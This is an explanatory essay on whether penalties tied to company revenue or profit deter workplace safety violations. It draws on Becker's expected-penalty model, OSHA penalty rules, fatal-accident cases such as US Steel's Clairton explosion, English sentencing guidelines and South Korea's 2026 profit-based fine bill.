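# Whether penalties proportional to revenue deter corporate safety violations

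## What a revenue-based penalty is and how a fine is meant to deter

A revenue-based penalty is one whose amount, or legal maximum, depends on a company's revenue. Many fines for endangering workers have no such link, so the same fine can be a much heavier burden for one company than for another. In the United States, the most that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, can charge in 2026 for one wilful or repeated violation is $165,514 (Gilmore, 2026, *2026 OSHA Civil Penalties Update*). A workshop with half a million dollars of sales and a thin margin might close if it had to pay that. The retailer Walmart, which reports revenue of $713 billion for its last fiscal year (Walmart, 2026), takes in that amount roughly every seven seconds. OSHA can reduce penalties for small employers (by 80 per cent for a serious wilful violation where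 there are no more than twenty workers), but the maximum is the same for every larger company.

Lawmakers in several countries have tied penalties to what a company earns. Whether this makes workplaces safer depends on exactly what they tie the penalties to and how companies respond to fines.

### Revenue, profit and four ways to set a fine

Revenue is the money a company takes in from sales in a year, before any costs are subtracted. British and European lawyers call it turnover. Operating profit is what remains after the costs of running the business, but before interest and tax. Walmart's operating profit for the same year was $29.82 billion, according to Retail Insight Network's *Walmart FY26 revenue rises 4.7%*, or about four cents on each dollar of sales. A penalty of 5 per cent of revenue would therefore cost Walmart about $35.7 billion, more than its operating profit, while 5 per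 cent of operating profit would be about $1.5 billion. A company running at a loss would owe nothing under a penalty based on profit, but would still owe 5 per cent of its revenue under one based on revenue.

The penalty base is the quantity from which an authority calculates a penalty, such as revenue, operating profit, the harm done, or a fixed sum for each violation. The penalty cap is the legal maximum and does not indicate what companies usually pay. "Penalty" covers both criminal fines and administrative charges paid to the state, but not compensation to injured workers or their families.

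Four designs are in use:

- A fixed sum per violation, such as OSHA's.
- Bands set by company size. For the gravest safety offences, courts in England and Wales start from £250,000 if the company's revenue is £2 million or less and from £4 million if it is £50 million or more, under the Sentencing Council's *Health and Safety Offences, Corporate Manslaughter and Food Safety and Hygiene Offences* (2015).
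- A true percentage. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority or FCA, starts from between 0 and 20 per cent of a firm's relevant revenue, in five steps of seriousness.
- A percentage that serves only as a maximum. South Korea's National Assembly passed a bill on 1 October 2026 that allows fines of up to 5 per cent of operating profit when three or more workers die within a year and the company broke safety rules, according to The Korea Times' *Nat'l Assembly passes bill introducing profit-based penalties over workplace deaths* (2026).

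Only a fine set as a percentage of revenue is proportional, though newspapers tend to describe every type except the fixed sum as "linked to" a company's size. Under the British bands, the £250,000 starting point is 12.5 per cent of revenue for a company that sells £2 million a year. The £4 million starting point is 8 per cent for a company that sells £50 million, and 0.08 per cent for one that sells £5 billion. The Sentencing Council knew before it adopted the guideline that the smallest organisations would lose the largest share of their turnover. Courts may go beyond the band for a very large company, and a lawyer at the firm Pinsent Masons thinks later amendments could significantly raise the starting points for such companies.

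A percentage cap guarantees even less, because it sets only the maximum. An authority that may take up to 5 per cent of operating profit may also take a hundredth of that, so it needs another rule for choosing the amount. Supporters of the Korean bill presented the cap as an advantage. Lee Yong-woo, a ruling-party lawmaker, told the Assembly that fears of enormous fines were a distortion, because the penalty was capped and based on operating profit, not sales. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act also sets percentage maximums, but bases them on worldwide revenue.

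### When a violation pays

The usual account of how a fine deters comes from the economist Gary Becker. His *Crime and Punishment* (1968) treated an offence as a choice like any other, which a person makes if he expects to gain more from it than from other uses of his time and resources. Earlier theories had explained crime by upbringing, disenchantment or even the shape of the skull. Becker held that offenders have the same basic motivation as everyone else but face different costs and benefits.

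Take a company that weighs only money. Let *b* be what it saves by a violation, *F* the penalty, and *p* the chance that it will have to pay. If nobody catches it, the company keeps *b*. If somebody does, it is left with *b* − *F*. Weighted by their chances, these two outcomes average

(1 − *p*) × *b* + *p* × (*b* − *F*) = *b* − *p* × *F*.

Compliance, measured from the same starting point, brings in nothing. So the company complies when

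*p* × *F* > *b*.

The product *p* × *F* is the expected penalty.

Suppose a factory can save $100,000 by running its metal presses without guards. Inspectors visit one factory in five, and half of their visits end in a penalty, so the probability of a penalty, *p*, is 10 per cent. The penalty is $500,000, five times the saving, but the expected penalty is only $50,000. The company therefore comes out $50,000 ahead on average by leaving the guards off.

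If the penalty triples to $1.5 million and *p*, the chance of paying it, stays at 10 per cent, the expected penalty rises to $150,000 and guards become the cheaper choice. Tripling *p* to 30 per cent while the penalty stays at $500,000 also raises the expected penalty to $150,000. The company switches to guards at a penalty of $1 million if *p* stays at 10 per cent, or at a *p* of 20 per cent if the penalty stays at $500,000.

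More frequent detection cannot make up for a penalty smaller than the saving, because a probability cannot exceed one. If the saving were $600,000, a penalty of $500,000 would fail even with an inspector permanently on the factory floor. A low fixed maximum can create this problem. When *p* is very small, the penalty has to be very large. If inspectors caught one violation in a thousand, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million to protect the workers at those presses.

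The British guideline contains a rule similar to Becker's but weaker. Courts should make sure that offending is not cheaper than taking precautions, and the Sentencing Council tells them to normally add any measurable saving the company made to the fine. But judges see only the companies that inspectors caught. In the example, a $500,000 fine meets the guideline's standard because it exceeds the $100,000 saving by $400,000. The violation is still profitable on average, because nine in ten companies that commit it never reach court.

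The inequality does not include revenue. Two factories with the same presses, the same saving and the same chance of an inspection therefore face the same decision, even if one belongs to a company a thousand times larger. Anyone who wants to tie penalties to revenue needs another argument, such as that large companies save more by a violation, that they are better at escaping punishment, or that real companies do not decide in this way.

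Becker's essay already gives one reason to doubt that they do. Tripling *p* and tripling *F* had the same effect in the example only because the company cared about averages alone. Becker showed that an offender who dislikes risk responds more to a larger penalty, and one who enjoys risk responds more to a higher chance of conviction. The difference can matter more to a small company than to a large one. A 10 per cent chance of a $1 million fine and a 20 per cent chance of a $500,000 fine both have an expected penalty of $100,000. The owner of a workshop worth $1.2 million may dread the $1 million fine far more, since it would take nearly everything. A company on Walmart's scale has little reason to care which of the two it faces.

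People with experience of the courts commonly hold that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. Becker cited estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States, including burglary and robbery, that were consistent with this view. But individuals committed those crimes, mostly against other individuals, so the estimates are weak evidence about how a board that answers to shareholders and takes legal advice responds to penalties.

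A company also differs from Becker's offender because the person who makes the decision is often not the one who pays the fine. A plant manager who doesn't install the safety guards may earn a bonus for low costs, while the shareholders pay any fine. Economists call this a principal-agent relationship, in which one party acts on behalf of another but has interests of its own. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005), a survey of the work that followed Becker, treats it as an extension of the basic theory, but it may be more central to corporate safety.

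### Whom a fine deters, and how anyone could tell

A fine can deter the company that pays it from further violations, which is called specific deterrence. A fine, or the threat of one, can also deter other companies, which is called general deterrence. British financial regulators aim for both. Under the principles in the FCA's *DEPP 6.5 Determining the appropriate level of financial penalty*, a penalty should deter the firm that committed the breach "and others" from similar breaches.

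A fine can deter both the company that pays it (specific deterrence) and other companies that learn of it (general deterrence). For example, a press factory that pays a $500,000 fine may then fit guards to its machines, and a competitor that reads about the case may fit them too. Researchers can easily miss the competitor's response. A study that follows only fined companies leaves it out, and a study that uses the competitor as the unfined comparison is more misleading, because both factories have become safer and the fine seems to have had no effect. General deterrence can occur even without fines if companies believe that the authority would use its powers.

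The money collected is a poor measure of success for the same reason. Suppose a thousand factories like the one above all lack guards. If the penalty is $500,000, inspectors penalise a hundred of them and the state collects $50 million. If the penalty rises to $900,000, the expected penalty is $90,000, still below the $100,000 saving, so no factory fits a guard and the state collects $90 million. At $1.5 million, every factory fits a guard and the state collects nothing.

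Becker treated fines as a transfer, because the rest of society gains what the offender loses, apart from the cost of collection. His measure of social loss counts the damage from offences and the cost of catching and punishing offenders. In workplace safety, deterrence should therefore mean fewer violations, such as unguarded presses, or fewer injuries, such as crushed hands, than there would have been without the penalty.

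That last comparison is hard to make. *Workplace deaths hit record low in first half of year* (Jeong, 2026) reports preliminary figures showing that 253 workers died in workplace accidents in South Korea in the first half of 2026, down 11.8 per cent from a year earlier and the lowest first-half figure since government records began in 2022. The Assembly passed its profit-based penalties only in October, after this fall. Had it passed them a year earlier, their supporters would very likely have credited them with the improvement. Deaths in manufacturing rose from 67 to 92, largely because of a few disasters, including a factory fire that killed fourteen people. Death counts are hard to falsify, but they are small enough for one fire to reverse a trend. Injury counts are larger but depend on companies reporting injuries.

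### Three views

Some argue that penalties should grow with the company, because a sum too small to notice in its accounts will not change what it does. Others would set the penalty by the harm done and the chance of being caught, whatever the offender's size. Becker held this second view. Later in the essay, which the National Bureau of Economic Research reprinted in 1974, he rejected fines in proportion to income, disagreeing with the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wanted every fine fitted to the offender's fortune. A third group holds that bad publicity and the personal liability of managers deter more than any amount the company itself might pay.

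Much of this dispute is about facts. The most basic question is whether companies respond to the amount of a fine or mainly to being inspected and penalized, whatever the amount. If the amount hardly matters, the arguments of Becker's side and of the advocates of revenue-based penalties both fail, because both depend on setting *F* correctly. The two sides also disagree about whether tying fines to revenue or profit has worked where governments have tried it.

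They also disagree about whether larger fines lead companies to conceal hazards, that is, to keep known dangers from their workers or from inspectors. Concealment lowers *p*. Suppose the press factory, faced with the new $1.5 million penalty, hides its unguarded machines well enough to cut the chance of paying from 10 per cent to 3. Its expected penalty is then $45,000, less than the $50,000 it faced before the increase.

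## Fines for fatal and concealed hazards compared with company revenue

The $500,000 penalty in the press factory example is about three times the maximum OSHA fine for a single violation, and thirty times the maximum for a violation that is neither wilful nor repeated. The amount an American employer pays depends on how OSHA classifies the violation, how many violations it counts, how many people the employer has on staff, and what the two sides later agree, but not on the employer's revenue.

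### How OSHA calculates a penalty

OSHA calls a violation serious if it could well cause death or grave injury and the employer knew or should have known of the danger. A violation is wilful if the employer intentionally disregarded the law or was plainly indifferent to safety. It is a repeat if OSHA cited the employer for a very similar violation within the past five years. The maximum fine in 2026 is $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeat violation. Neither maximum rose this year because the law ties the annual increase to the previous October's consumer price index and, as Gilmore explains, the government shutdown kept statisticians from producing the index for October 2025.

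Under OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, an inspector rates how bad the worst reasonably predictable injury would be and how likely it is. For a serious violation, the two ratings give a starting amount between $7,093 and $16,550. OSHA then takes off a percentage for each of these that applies:

- Size: 70 per cent for employers with up to 25 workers, 30 per cent for 26 to 100, 10 per cent for 101 to 250, and nothing above that.
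- Good faith: 15 or 25 per cent for an effective safety programme.
- History: 20 per cent if inspectors have never visited, or found nothing serious in the past five years.
- Quick fix: 15 per cent for a permanent repair, normally within five days.

Each percentage applies to what the previous one left. A small employer that qualifies for everything, on the least grave kind of serious violation, therefore owes

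$7,093 × 0.30 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.85 = $1,085,

which is the lowest penalty OSHA proposes for a serious violation. An employer with more than 250 workers loses the size reduction and would owe $3,617. That is the full extent of the difference that size makes to a first offence, and OSHA measures it in employees. A commodity trader with twenty staff and a billion dollars of sales could get 70 per cent off.

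In July 2025, the US Department of Labor, which runs OSHA, extended the 70 per cent penalty reduction from employers with up to 10 workers to those with up to 25. Its deputy secretary, Keith Sonderling, argued that small employers acting in good faith should not face the same penalties as "large employers with abundant resources". The same reasoning would support increasing penalties for large employers, but OSHA does this only for repeat offenders. It multiplies the starting amount by five for a large employer's first repeat and by ten for the second. For employers with 250 workers or fewer, the multipliers are two and five. Ten times a starting amount of $16,550 is almost exactly the legal maximum, so a large company pays no more for a third or fourth repeat than for the second.

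The rules are stricter for the worst hazards. OSHA gives no reduction for good faith or quick fixes when a serious violation is in the highest gravity category, or when a violation is wilful or repeated. After a death, its area directors may refuse all reductions. They cannot exceed the maximum fine per violation, but in extreme cases they can charge each instance separately, with approval from Washington. FastDOL's *How OSHA actually calculates penalties* (2026), a guide from a company that sells enforcement data, gives the example of fifteen workers on an unguarded roof. The maximum fine would be $165,514 if OSHA charged one wilful violation and $2.48 million if it charged fifteen.

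### What employers pay after a death

The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, publishes an annual workplace safety survey called *Death on the Job*. EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High* reports figures from the 2026 edition. In the 2025 fiscal year, the median penalty for a worker's death was $16,550 in federal cases and $10,550 in states that run their own safety agencies. The federal median equals the maximum for one serious violation, so in at least half of federal cases the employer faced no more than that.

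The average federal penalty for a serious violation, fatal or not, was $4,678. These averages mostly describe small businesses. FastDOL found a median penalty of $4,965 for serious citations with the highest gravity score in the first quarter of 2026. That is exactly $16,550 after the 70 per cent size reduction, which suggests that the typical citation of this kind went to an employer with no more than 25 workers. A $16,550 penalty would take 3.3 per cent of the revenue of a workshop with $500,000 in sales. A typical penalty may therefore be a real burden to the typical employer who pays it, but it is a poor guide to the penalties large companies face.

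Employers also often pay less than the penalty OSHA first announces. In *OSHA's Discount on Danger*, McCluskey, McGarity and colleagues (2016) compared proposed and final penalties in 1,773 investigations of workplace deaths that OSHA opened between 2009 and 2012. The median proposed penalty was $7,900 and the median final penalty was $5,800, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA settlement policy puts workers at risk, report claims*. These amounts are out of date because the maximum for a serious violation was then $7,000, and Congress did not allow it to rise until 2016. However, employers still negotiate reductions with OSHA.

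Horn Packaging, a Massachusetts company, moved a box-making machine to a new plant. The chief executive ordered production to restart even though a technician had told him the machine lacked proper guards. In November 2011 an unguarded drive shaft caught and killed Russell Walker, a 29-year-old operator. OSHA found one wilful and eleven serious violations and estimated the penalty at $137,000. It took 10 per cent off each serious violation because the company was fairly small, which reduced the total to $130,300. In an informal settlement, it then cut that total by 40 per cent, to $78,180.

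By offering such discounts, OSHA can persuade employers to fix hazards sooner. An employer that contests a citation does not have to correct the hazard until the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent tribunal, decides the case, which can take years. McCluskey and colleagues accept that OSHA lacks the power to order immediate repairs but think the discounts are too generous. They would rule out any discount where the employer gained more from the violation than the proposed penalty.

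### Working out the ratio

On 11 August 2025 an explosion at US Steel's Clairton Coke Works, near Pittsburgh, killed two workers and injured twelve people. The following February, the US Department of Labor (2026) announced that OSHA had proposed penalties of $118,214 against US Steel and $61,473 against a cleaning contractor, MPW Industrial Services. Inspectors found that US Steel had not followed required safety procedures for work with flammable gas.

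To compare the penalty with revenue, one needs the company's sales in the year before the accident. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), which is hostile to both the company and the leaders of its union, calculated that US Steel took in $120,000 every four minutes in 2024. A year contains about 131,400 periods of four minutes, so annual revenue was roughly $15.8 billion. The ratio is

$118,214 ÷ $15,800,000,000 = 0.0000075,

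or 0.00075 per cent. US Steel would pay about $7.50 for every million dollars of sales. The same share of an $80,000 household income would be 60 cents. "Every four minutes" is a rounded figure, and actual revenue could be a billion dollars or more higher or lower, but no plausible correction would make the penalty a noticeable share of it.

Comparing the fine with the revenue of the parent company or the plant would change the share more. Nippon Steel of Japan had bought US Steel shortly before the explosion, and the fine would be an even smaller share of Nippon's revenue but a larger share of the Clairton plant's sales. The group's revenue better measures what the owners can afford, though a plant manager with a budget to meet may care more about the plant's.

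The table applies the same method to other cases. Revenue is for the year before the accident, except for BP and DuPont, where it is for the year before the penalty or settlement. The shares use the final penalty where there is one. The amounts for Massey Energy and DuPont, BP's final penalty and the revenues of all three companies are rounded, commonly reported figures and are less authoritative than the Labor Department's own figure for Clairton. Three of the employers are private companies that do not publish accounts, so for them the last column gives the revenue of which the penalty would be 1 per cent.

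| Case | Deaths or people exposed | Proposed penalty | Final penalty | Revenue | Penalty as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Steel, Clairton, 2025 | 2 dead, 12 injured | $118,214 | Contested | $15.8 billion | 0.00075% |
| BP, Texas City, penalty of 2009 | 15 dead in 2005 | $81.3 million | $64 million | $361 billion | 0.02% |
| Massey Energy, Upper Big Branch, 2010 | 29 dead | $10.8 million | $10.8 million | $2.7 billion | 0.4% |
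| DuPont, C8, settlement of 2005 | Tens of thousands exposed | Settled | $10.25 million | $27 billion | 0.04% |
| Horn Packaging, 2011 | 1 dead | $130,300 | $78,180 | Private | 1% at $7.8 million |
| Hagel Metal Fabrication, before 2015 | 1 dead | $317,000 | $200,000 | Private | 1% at $20 million |
| Revoli Construction, 2026 | 1 dead | $4.7 million | Not reported | Private | 1% at $470 million |

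BP's penalty is the largest OSHA has ever issued, according to Jordan Barab, who was acting head of the agency when it issued the penalty (Barab, 2026, *Workers Memorial Day 2026*). An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed fifteen workers in March 2005, and OSHA fined the company about $21 million that year. When inspectors returned in 2009, they found that BP had left many of the hazards uncorrected. The record penalty was about 0.02% of BP's annual revenue, or roughly two hours of sales.

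The penalties were probably a far larger share of revenue for the private companies. The penalty proposed against Revoli would almost certainly exceed 1 per cent of its sales, because few local building contractors sell close to $470 million a year. Hagel, where a laser-cutting machine crushed a 23-year-old worker, had 23 earlier citations, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Civil monetary penalties for labor violations are woefully insufficient to protect workers*. The company closed abruptly in 2015, although the institute does not claim that the $200,000 penalty was the cause.

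### Why the Clairton penalty was so low

After a trench collapse killed one worker, OSHA proposed fining Revoli almost forty times as much as it proposed fining US Steel after an explosion that killed two. The difference comes from the number and class of the violations. Revoli had 57, including seven wilful violations at $165,514 each and 33 repeat violations at $99,300 each. The fine for each repeat violation matches the manual's formula for an employer with a bad record, which multiplies $16,550 by five and then adds 20%.

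At Clairton, OSHA cited US Steel for seven serious violations and one lesser one. The maximum fine for these was $132,400. The proposed total equals the full $16,550 for each serious violation plus $2,364, so OSHA seems to have given the company no reductions on the serious ones, and the legal maximum is what limited the fine. If OSHA had classified all seven as wilful and been able to prove it, the total would have been about $1.2 million, still less than 0.01 per cent of the company's revenue.

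An earlier explosion at Clairton, in July 2010, burned several workers. OSHA cited US Steel for two wilful and eleven serious violations and fined it $143,500. The 2025 explosion killed two people and led to a smaller fine, even though the legal maximums had more than doubled since 2010.

US Steel and MPW have both contested their citations, so the Review Commission can now lower or cancel the penalties. *U.S. Steel Contests OSHA Violations*, a notice from the Pittsburgh environmental charity Group Against Smog & Pollution, lists ten violations for US Steel, while the Labor Department counted eight.

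English courts can impose larger fines. Their starting point for the most serious offences by large companies is £4 million, which is dozens of times what OSHA proposed at Clairton but only about 0.03 per cent of US Steel's revenue.

### Hazards that companies hid

Massey Energy and DuPont knew of dangers and kept them from the authorities. Massey's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia exploded in April 2010, killing 29 miners. American mine operators must record hazards in an examination book that inspectors can read. Federal investigators found that Massey's staff had recorded some hazards only in an internal book about production and maintenance. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, OSHA's counterpart for mines, set the penalty at $10.8 million. This was 0.4 per cent of revenue, the highest known share in the table, partly because Massey was much smaller than BP.

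DuPont used a chemical called C8, or PFOA, to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. By 1981 it had evidence that C8 could pass from a pregnant worker to her child. The Environmental Protection Agency accused DuPont of withholding this evidence for many years, along with data on C8 in local drinking water. American law requires companies to promptly report any evidence that a chemical poses a substantial risk. In 2005 DuPont settled without admitting liability, agreeing to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects.

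Comparing the penalty with a single year's revenue makes it look larger than it should in a case like DuPont's, because the company paid once but kept selling products made with C8 throughout the 24 years between the finding and the settlement. Spread over those years, $10.25 million is about $430,000 a year.

A table of penalties also leaves out concealed hazards that nobody discovered. The companies responsible paid nothing for them, so the average penalty for concealing a hazard must be lower than the average among known cases, by an unknown amount.

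### Profit, compensation and lost production

A fine is a larger share of a company's profit than of its revenue. The World Socialist Web Site calculated that in 2024 US Steel took in $120,000 in sales every four minutes and made that much profit every two hours and 45 minutes. That implies an annual profit of about $380 million. The proposed $120,000 penalty is only 0.03 per cent of that profit, though this is some forty times its share of revenue.

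Other costs can be much larger than the fine. After Upper Big Branch, the coal company Alpha Natural Resources bought Massey and reached an agreement with federal prosecutors worth about $209 million. About $46.5 million went to the families of the dead and two survivors, $80 million to safety improvements and $48 million to research on mine safety. The remaining $35 million or so paid Massey's outstanding penalties, including the $10.8 million for the explosion. The agreement was worth nearly 8 per cent of Massey's 2009 revenue, about twenty times as much as the explosion penalty alone. Not all of it was a loss to Alpha, because the company needed safe mines anyway.

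In the Texas City and C8 disasters, government penalties were smaller than the sums companies committed to victims. BP pleaded guilty to an environmental crime over Texas City and paid a $50 million criminal fine, and it set aside more than $1.5 billion to compensate victims. In 2017, DuPont and its spin-off Chemours agreed to pay about $671 million, 65 times DuPont's 2005 penalty, to some 3,550 people who blamed C8 for their illnesses.

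Such cases are exceptional, however, and criminal prosecution is especially rare. EHS Today reports 144 prosecutions over workers' deaths under the Occupational Safety and Health Act since 1970, while 5,070 workers died of injuries in 2024. In most American states, workers' compensation insurance pays for an injury and, in exchange, the worker generally cannot sue the employer. The insurance spreads the employer's cost over years of premiums and other policyholders.

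Lost production can be a significant cost even when nobody sues. US Steel's revenue is about $43 million a day, so if the Clairton explosion cost the company 1 per cent of one day's sales, that loss would be more than three times the proposed penalty. The Texas City refinery did not return to full output for years, partly because Hurricane Rita forced it to close in September 2005.

A company that weighs only money would include these costs, but they arise in a different way from a penalty. Inspectors can fine an employer for an unguarded press that has never hurt anyone, while compensation and lost output follow only if there is an accident. Let *q* be the chance that the hazard causes an accident and *L* the resulting cost to the company, apart from the penalty. The condition for compliance then becomes

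*p* × *F* + *q* × *L* > *b*.

In the press factory, leaving the guards off saved $100,000 (*b*), and the expected penalty was $50,000. Suppose that missing guards also have a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that would cost the company $4 million. This adds $40,000, for a total expected cost of $90,000, so the factory still saves money by leaving the guards off. If the accident would cost $6 million, the total rises to $110,000, and installing the guards is cheaper even with the same fine. A company facing a small penalty may therefore still have a financial reason to be careful.

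### Small beside the company, or small beside the saving

The table leaves little doubt that penalties for deadly hazards are small compared with the revenue of large American companies. It does not show that the penalties were smaller than what the companies saved by violating safety rules, which is the comparison that matters in Becker's account.

The explosion at Clairton began when a cast-iron gas valve made in 1953 split open, according to US Chemical Safety Board findings reported by the World Socialist Web Site. The board also found three more cracked valves in the same system. As a hypothetical example, if US Steel could have prevented the disaster with better procedures costing $50,000, the proposed penalty would be more than twice what the company saved by not adopting them. If prevention had instead required replacing old valves throughout the plant for a hypothetical $20 million,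 the penalty would be about half a per cent of the saving. The penalty is 0.00075 per cent of revenue in either case.

A guard for one drive shaft, plus a few days' delay in restarting production, would probably have cost Horn Packaging much less than its $78,180 penalty. Yet the chief executive restarted the machine without the guard. He may have thought an inspection unlikely, and reasonably so, since EHS Today reports that federal OSHA has only enough inspectors to visit each workplace once every 191 years. He may equally have thought an accident unlikely, or not have thought about the fine at all. A larger penalty would have been more likely to change his decision if he thought an inspection unlikely than if he never considered the fine.

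OSHA's records seldom show whether an employer's savings from a violation exceeded the penalty, because the agency does not need to know what the employer saved. The law tells it to consider the gravity of the violation and the employer's size, good faith and history. McCluskey and colleagues propose allowing no discount where the gain exceeds the penalty, which would require officials to estimate the saving before they negotiate.

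Researchers have made this comparison for unpaid wages. The Economic Policy Institute describes a study from the Peterson Institute for International Economics, which found that paying legal wages is cheaper only if an employer expects at least a 78 to 88 per cent chance of being caught. The true chance may be as low as 2 per cent. The threshold is high because an employer who is caught typically owes the missing wages and little more. At 78 per cent, the break-even point implies a total bill of about $1.28 for every dollar underpaid. The saving from underpayment is the money that the workers did not receive, whereas the saving from an old valve depends on what the company would otherwise have spent, and when.

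## The case for making fines grow with the company

Officials seldom know how much an employer saved by a violation, so supporters of revenue-based penalties would base fines on the size of the company instead. These supporters include the Sentencing Council, which writes guidelines for courts in England and Wales, and the lawmakers behind the Korean bill, who measured size by profit.

Trade unions often support such penalties, though some of their arguments would justify raising fines for small companies as much as for large ones. For example, Unite, a British union, told the Sentencing Council that courts should treat safety offences like other violent crimes. Phil Whitehurst of the GMB union told the construction magazine Building that fines "have to reflect the seriousness of what is being caused".

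### A price that a large company can budget for

The Economic Policy Institute calls American penalties for labour violations a "cost of doing business" and compares them with other federal maximums. When it wrote, an employer who wilfully broke the child labour laws faced at most $120,230, even if a child died, while an insider trader faced up to $2.16 million. Congress could close that gap by raising the fixed sum, and the institute does not propose a percentage of revenue.

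The argument for fines based on a percentage of revenue is that a large company can budget for fixed ones. Suppose a company owns a thousand factories whose presses have no guards, and each factory has a 10 per cent chance of a $500,000 penalty in a given year. The company can expect about a hundred penalties a year and, if inspections are independent of one another, between 81 and 119 in nineteen years out of twenty. It can therefore set aside $40 million to $60 million a year, against the $100 million it saves by not installing guards. The owner of a single factory would pay either nothing or $500,000, and could not spread that risk across other factories.

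Higher penalties for repeat violations make it harder for a company to budget for fines, but only until the penalties reach the legal maximum. A penalty of 1 per cent of the whole company's annual revenue for each violation would make such budgeting impossible, since a hundred violations would cost a full year's sales.

Korean ministers and lawmakers made a similar complaint. The Dong-Ilbo's *Labor unions and employers clash over workplace safety rules* (2025) quotes labour minister Kim Young-hoon as saying that existing punishments had mostly been "small fines and suspended sentences". In November 2024, three researchers suffocated during a vehicle test at Hyundai Motor's Ulsan plant, and the company was fined 545 million won. The Korea Times' *Ruling party pushes 5% profit fine for workplace deaths amid business worries* (2026) estimates that the party's bill would have exposed Hyundai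 to a fine of 330 billion won, about 600 times as much.

The Korea Times also reported that Lee Yong-woo had assured the Assembly fines would not reach hundreds of billions of won, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate. The ministry might impose far less than the maximum, but if companies expect this, the maximum will deter them much less.

### Equal treatment as an equal burden

Finland, Germany and several other European countries use "day fines" to make a punishment weigh equally on rich and poor. A German court decides how many days' income an offence deserves, then multiplies that number by what the offender takes home in a day. A 30-day fine is €1,800 for someone who takes home €60 a day and €18,000 for someone who takes home €600.

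English law applies a looser version of this idea to companies. Courts must consider an offender's finances, and a 2010 guideline said that "a wealthy defendant should pay a larger fine than a poor one". The Sentencing Council found that fines did not always follow this principle. It compared two companies that had each caused a death, were similarly to blame and had pleaded guilty early. One, with revenue of about £350 million, paid £175,000, or 0.05 per cent of revenue, while the other, with revenue of about £1 million, paid £70,000, or 7 per cent.

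Equalising those two burdens would be awkward, because the larger company would pay £24.5 million at 7 per cent, while a rate of 0.05 per cent would fine the smaller one £500 for a death. The Council wanted to keep the principle that a fine for a death should seldom be below £100,000, so its guideline only narrows the gap.

The Confederation of British Industry, an employers' group, objected that companies of different sizes would receive "grossly different fines for similar incidents". It wanted companies to pay similar amounts for similar offences, while the Council wanted fines to be equally burdensome for large and small companies.

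The fairness argument for day fines is weaker when applied to companies. A hundred euros matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, but a company does not experience hardship when it pays a fine. Its shareholders bear the loss, and a nurse with a pension invested in Walmart may be much poorer than the owner of a workshop. Supporters can reply that the fine is meant to change the company's decisions, whoever bears the cost. That is a reasonable answer, but it justifies the fine by deterrence rather than fairness.

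Day fines also depend on income, which is closer to profit than to revenue. The Electrical Contractors' Association told the Council that a contractor with revenue of £10 million might make a profit of only £100,000. The guideline's starting fine for a company of that size is £160,000 when the risk of harm was in the gravest category but the company was only moderately to blame. That is more than a year and a half of the contractor's profit. A software company with the same revenue and a 20 per cent profit margin would earn that much profit in about a month. Under the guideline, courts should therefore consider lowering the fine for a company with a thin margin and raising it for one with a wide margin.

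### A figure that is easy to find

The Sentencing Council began with revenue because judges can easily find it in a company's accounts and companies can manipulate it less than other measures. For example, a parent company can shrink a subsidiary's profit by charging it a high fee to use a brand, but this doesn't change the subsidiary's revenue.

A company may also make no profit at all. Under the version of the Korean bill that a parliamentary committee approved in February 2026, a company with little or no operating profit would face a maximum fine of 3 billion won. If Hyundai had made no profit, its maximum would have been less than a hundredth of the 330 billion won estimate. The Asia Business Daily reported bitter jokes in the construction industry that it might be better to run a loss.

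The amount a company saves through a violation is even harder to establish. Britain's workplace safety and food safety regulators told the Council that courts had no mechanism for calculating it. The Council responded by letting courts use regulators' information about the general costs of obeying the law. Courts need no such estimate to base a fine on revenue, which a company can look up before it decides whether to take a risk.

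It can be difficult to decide whose revenue to count. English courts normally consider only the company before them. If a builder with £1 billion in revenue hands its roofing to a firm with £1 million, and only the roofer is convicted, the court would normally base the fine on the £1 million. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, accused large builders of outsourcing dangerous tasks to subcontractors to save costs, according to The Korea Herald's *Lee calls for tough penalties for recurring industrial accidents*. He wanted the main contractors held responsible as well.

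A fine set as a percentage of revenue also keeps up with inflation and company growth without new legislation. Between 1990 and 2016 consumer prices rose by about 80 per cent, while OSHA's maximum fine for a serious violation stayed at $7,000. OSHA now adjusts the maximum for inflation each year, but a company whose sales grow tenfold still faces the same maximum, which is then a tenth as large relative to its sales. A percentage fine would also fall when sales fall, so an oil company could face a much smaller fine after a sharp drop in crude prices even though its refineries were just as hazardous.

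### Reaching the board

The Sentencing Council wants a fine to have "a real economic impact" that makes both managers and shareholders recognize the need for safety. This addresses the principal-agent problem that arises when shareholders pay the fines for a manager's decisions. A workshop owner feels any penalty directly, but in a large company a plant may pay a small fine from its own budget, or the legal department may settle it, and the directors may never hear of it.

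A penalty that matters to investors is harder to ignore. Auditors often treat an error of about 5 per cent of pre-tax profit as large enough to affect an investor's judgement. For US Steel, which made a profit of roughly $380 million in 2024, that would be about $19 million, or about 160 times the proposed Clairton penalty. Directors facing a loss that large may order inspections of other plants or tie managers' bonuses to safety. Because the threshold rises with profit, a fixed penalty that alarms the board of a small company can go unnoticed in a large one.

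Large companies are also better able to respond to the threat of punishment. At a public meeting in January 2026, Yoo Sung-gyu, a Korean labour attorney, said that many small employers do not know what to change, however severe the punishment. OhmyNews' *김영훈 장관 "산재대책, 당근은 맛있게 채찍은 아프게"* (2026) reported that the labour minister, Kim Young-hoon, agreed. He promised more support for small workplaces, and financial sanctions for companies that could prevent repeated accidents but did not. That November he singled out employers who cut safety spending to protect their profits, according to The Korea Times' *Labor minister urges tougher action on industrial accidents* (2026).

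Business lawyers doubted that larger fines would deter safety violations. The firm DWF told the Sentencing Council that businesses do not set out to break the law, and TLT said it had seen no evidence that harsher sentences for large organisations would improve safety. The Council replied that it was applying established and fair principles of sentencing, which does not settle whether the fines would deter violations. Unions also want measures besides fines. The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions welcomed the bill but regretted that it left out unions' right to stop work.

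### What has to grow with revenue

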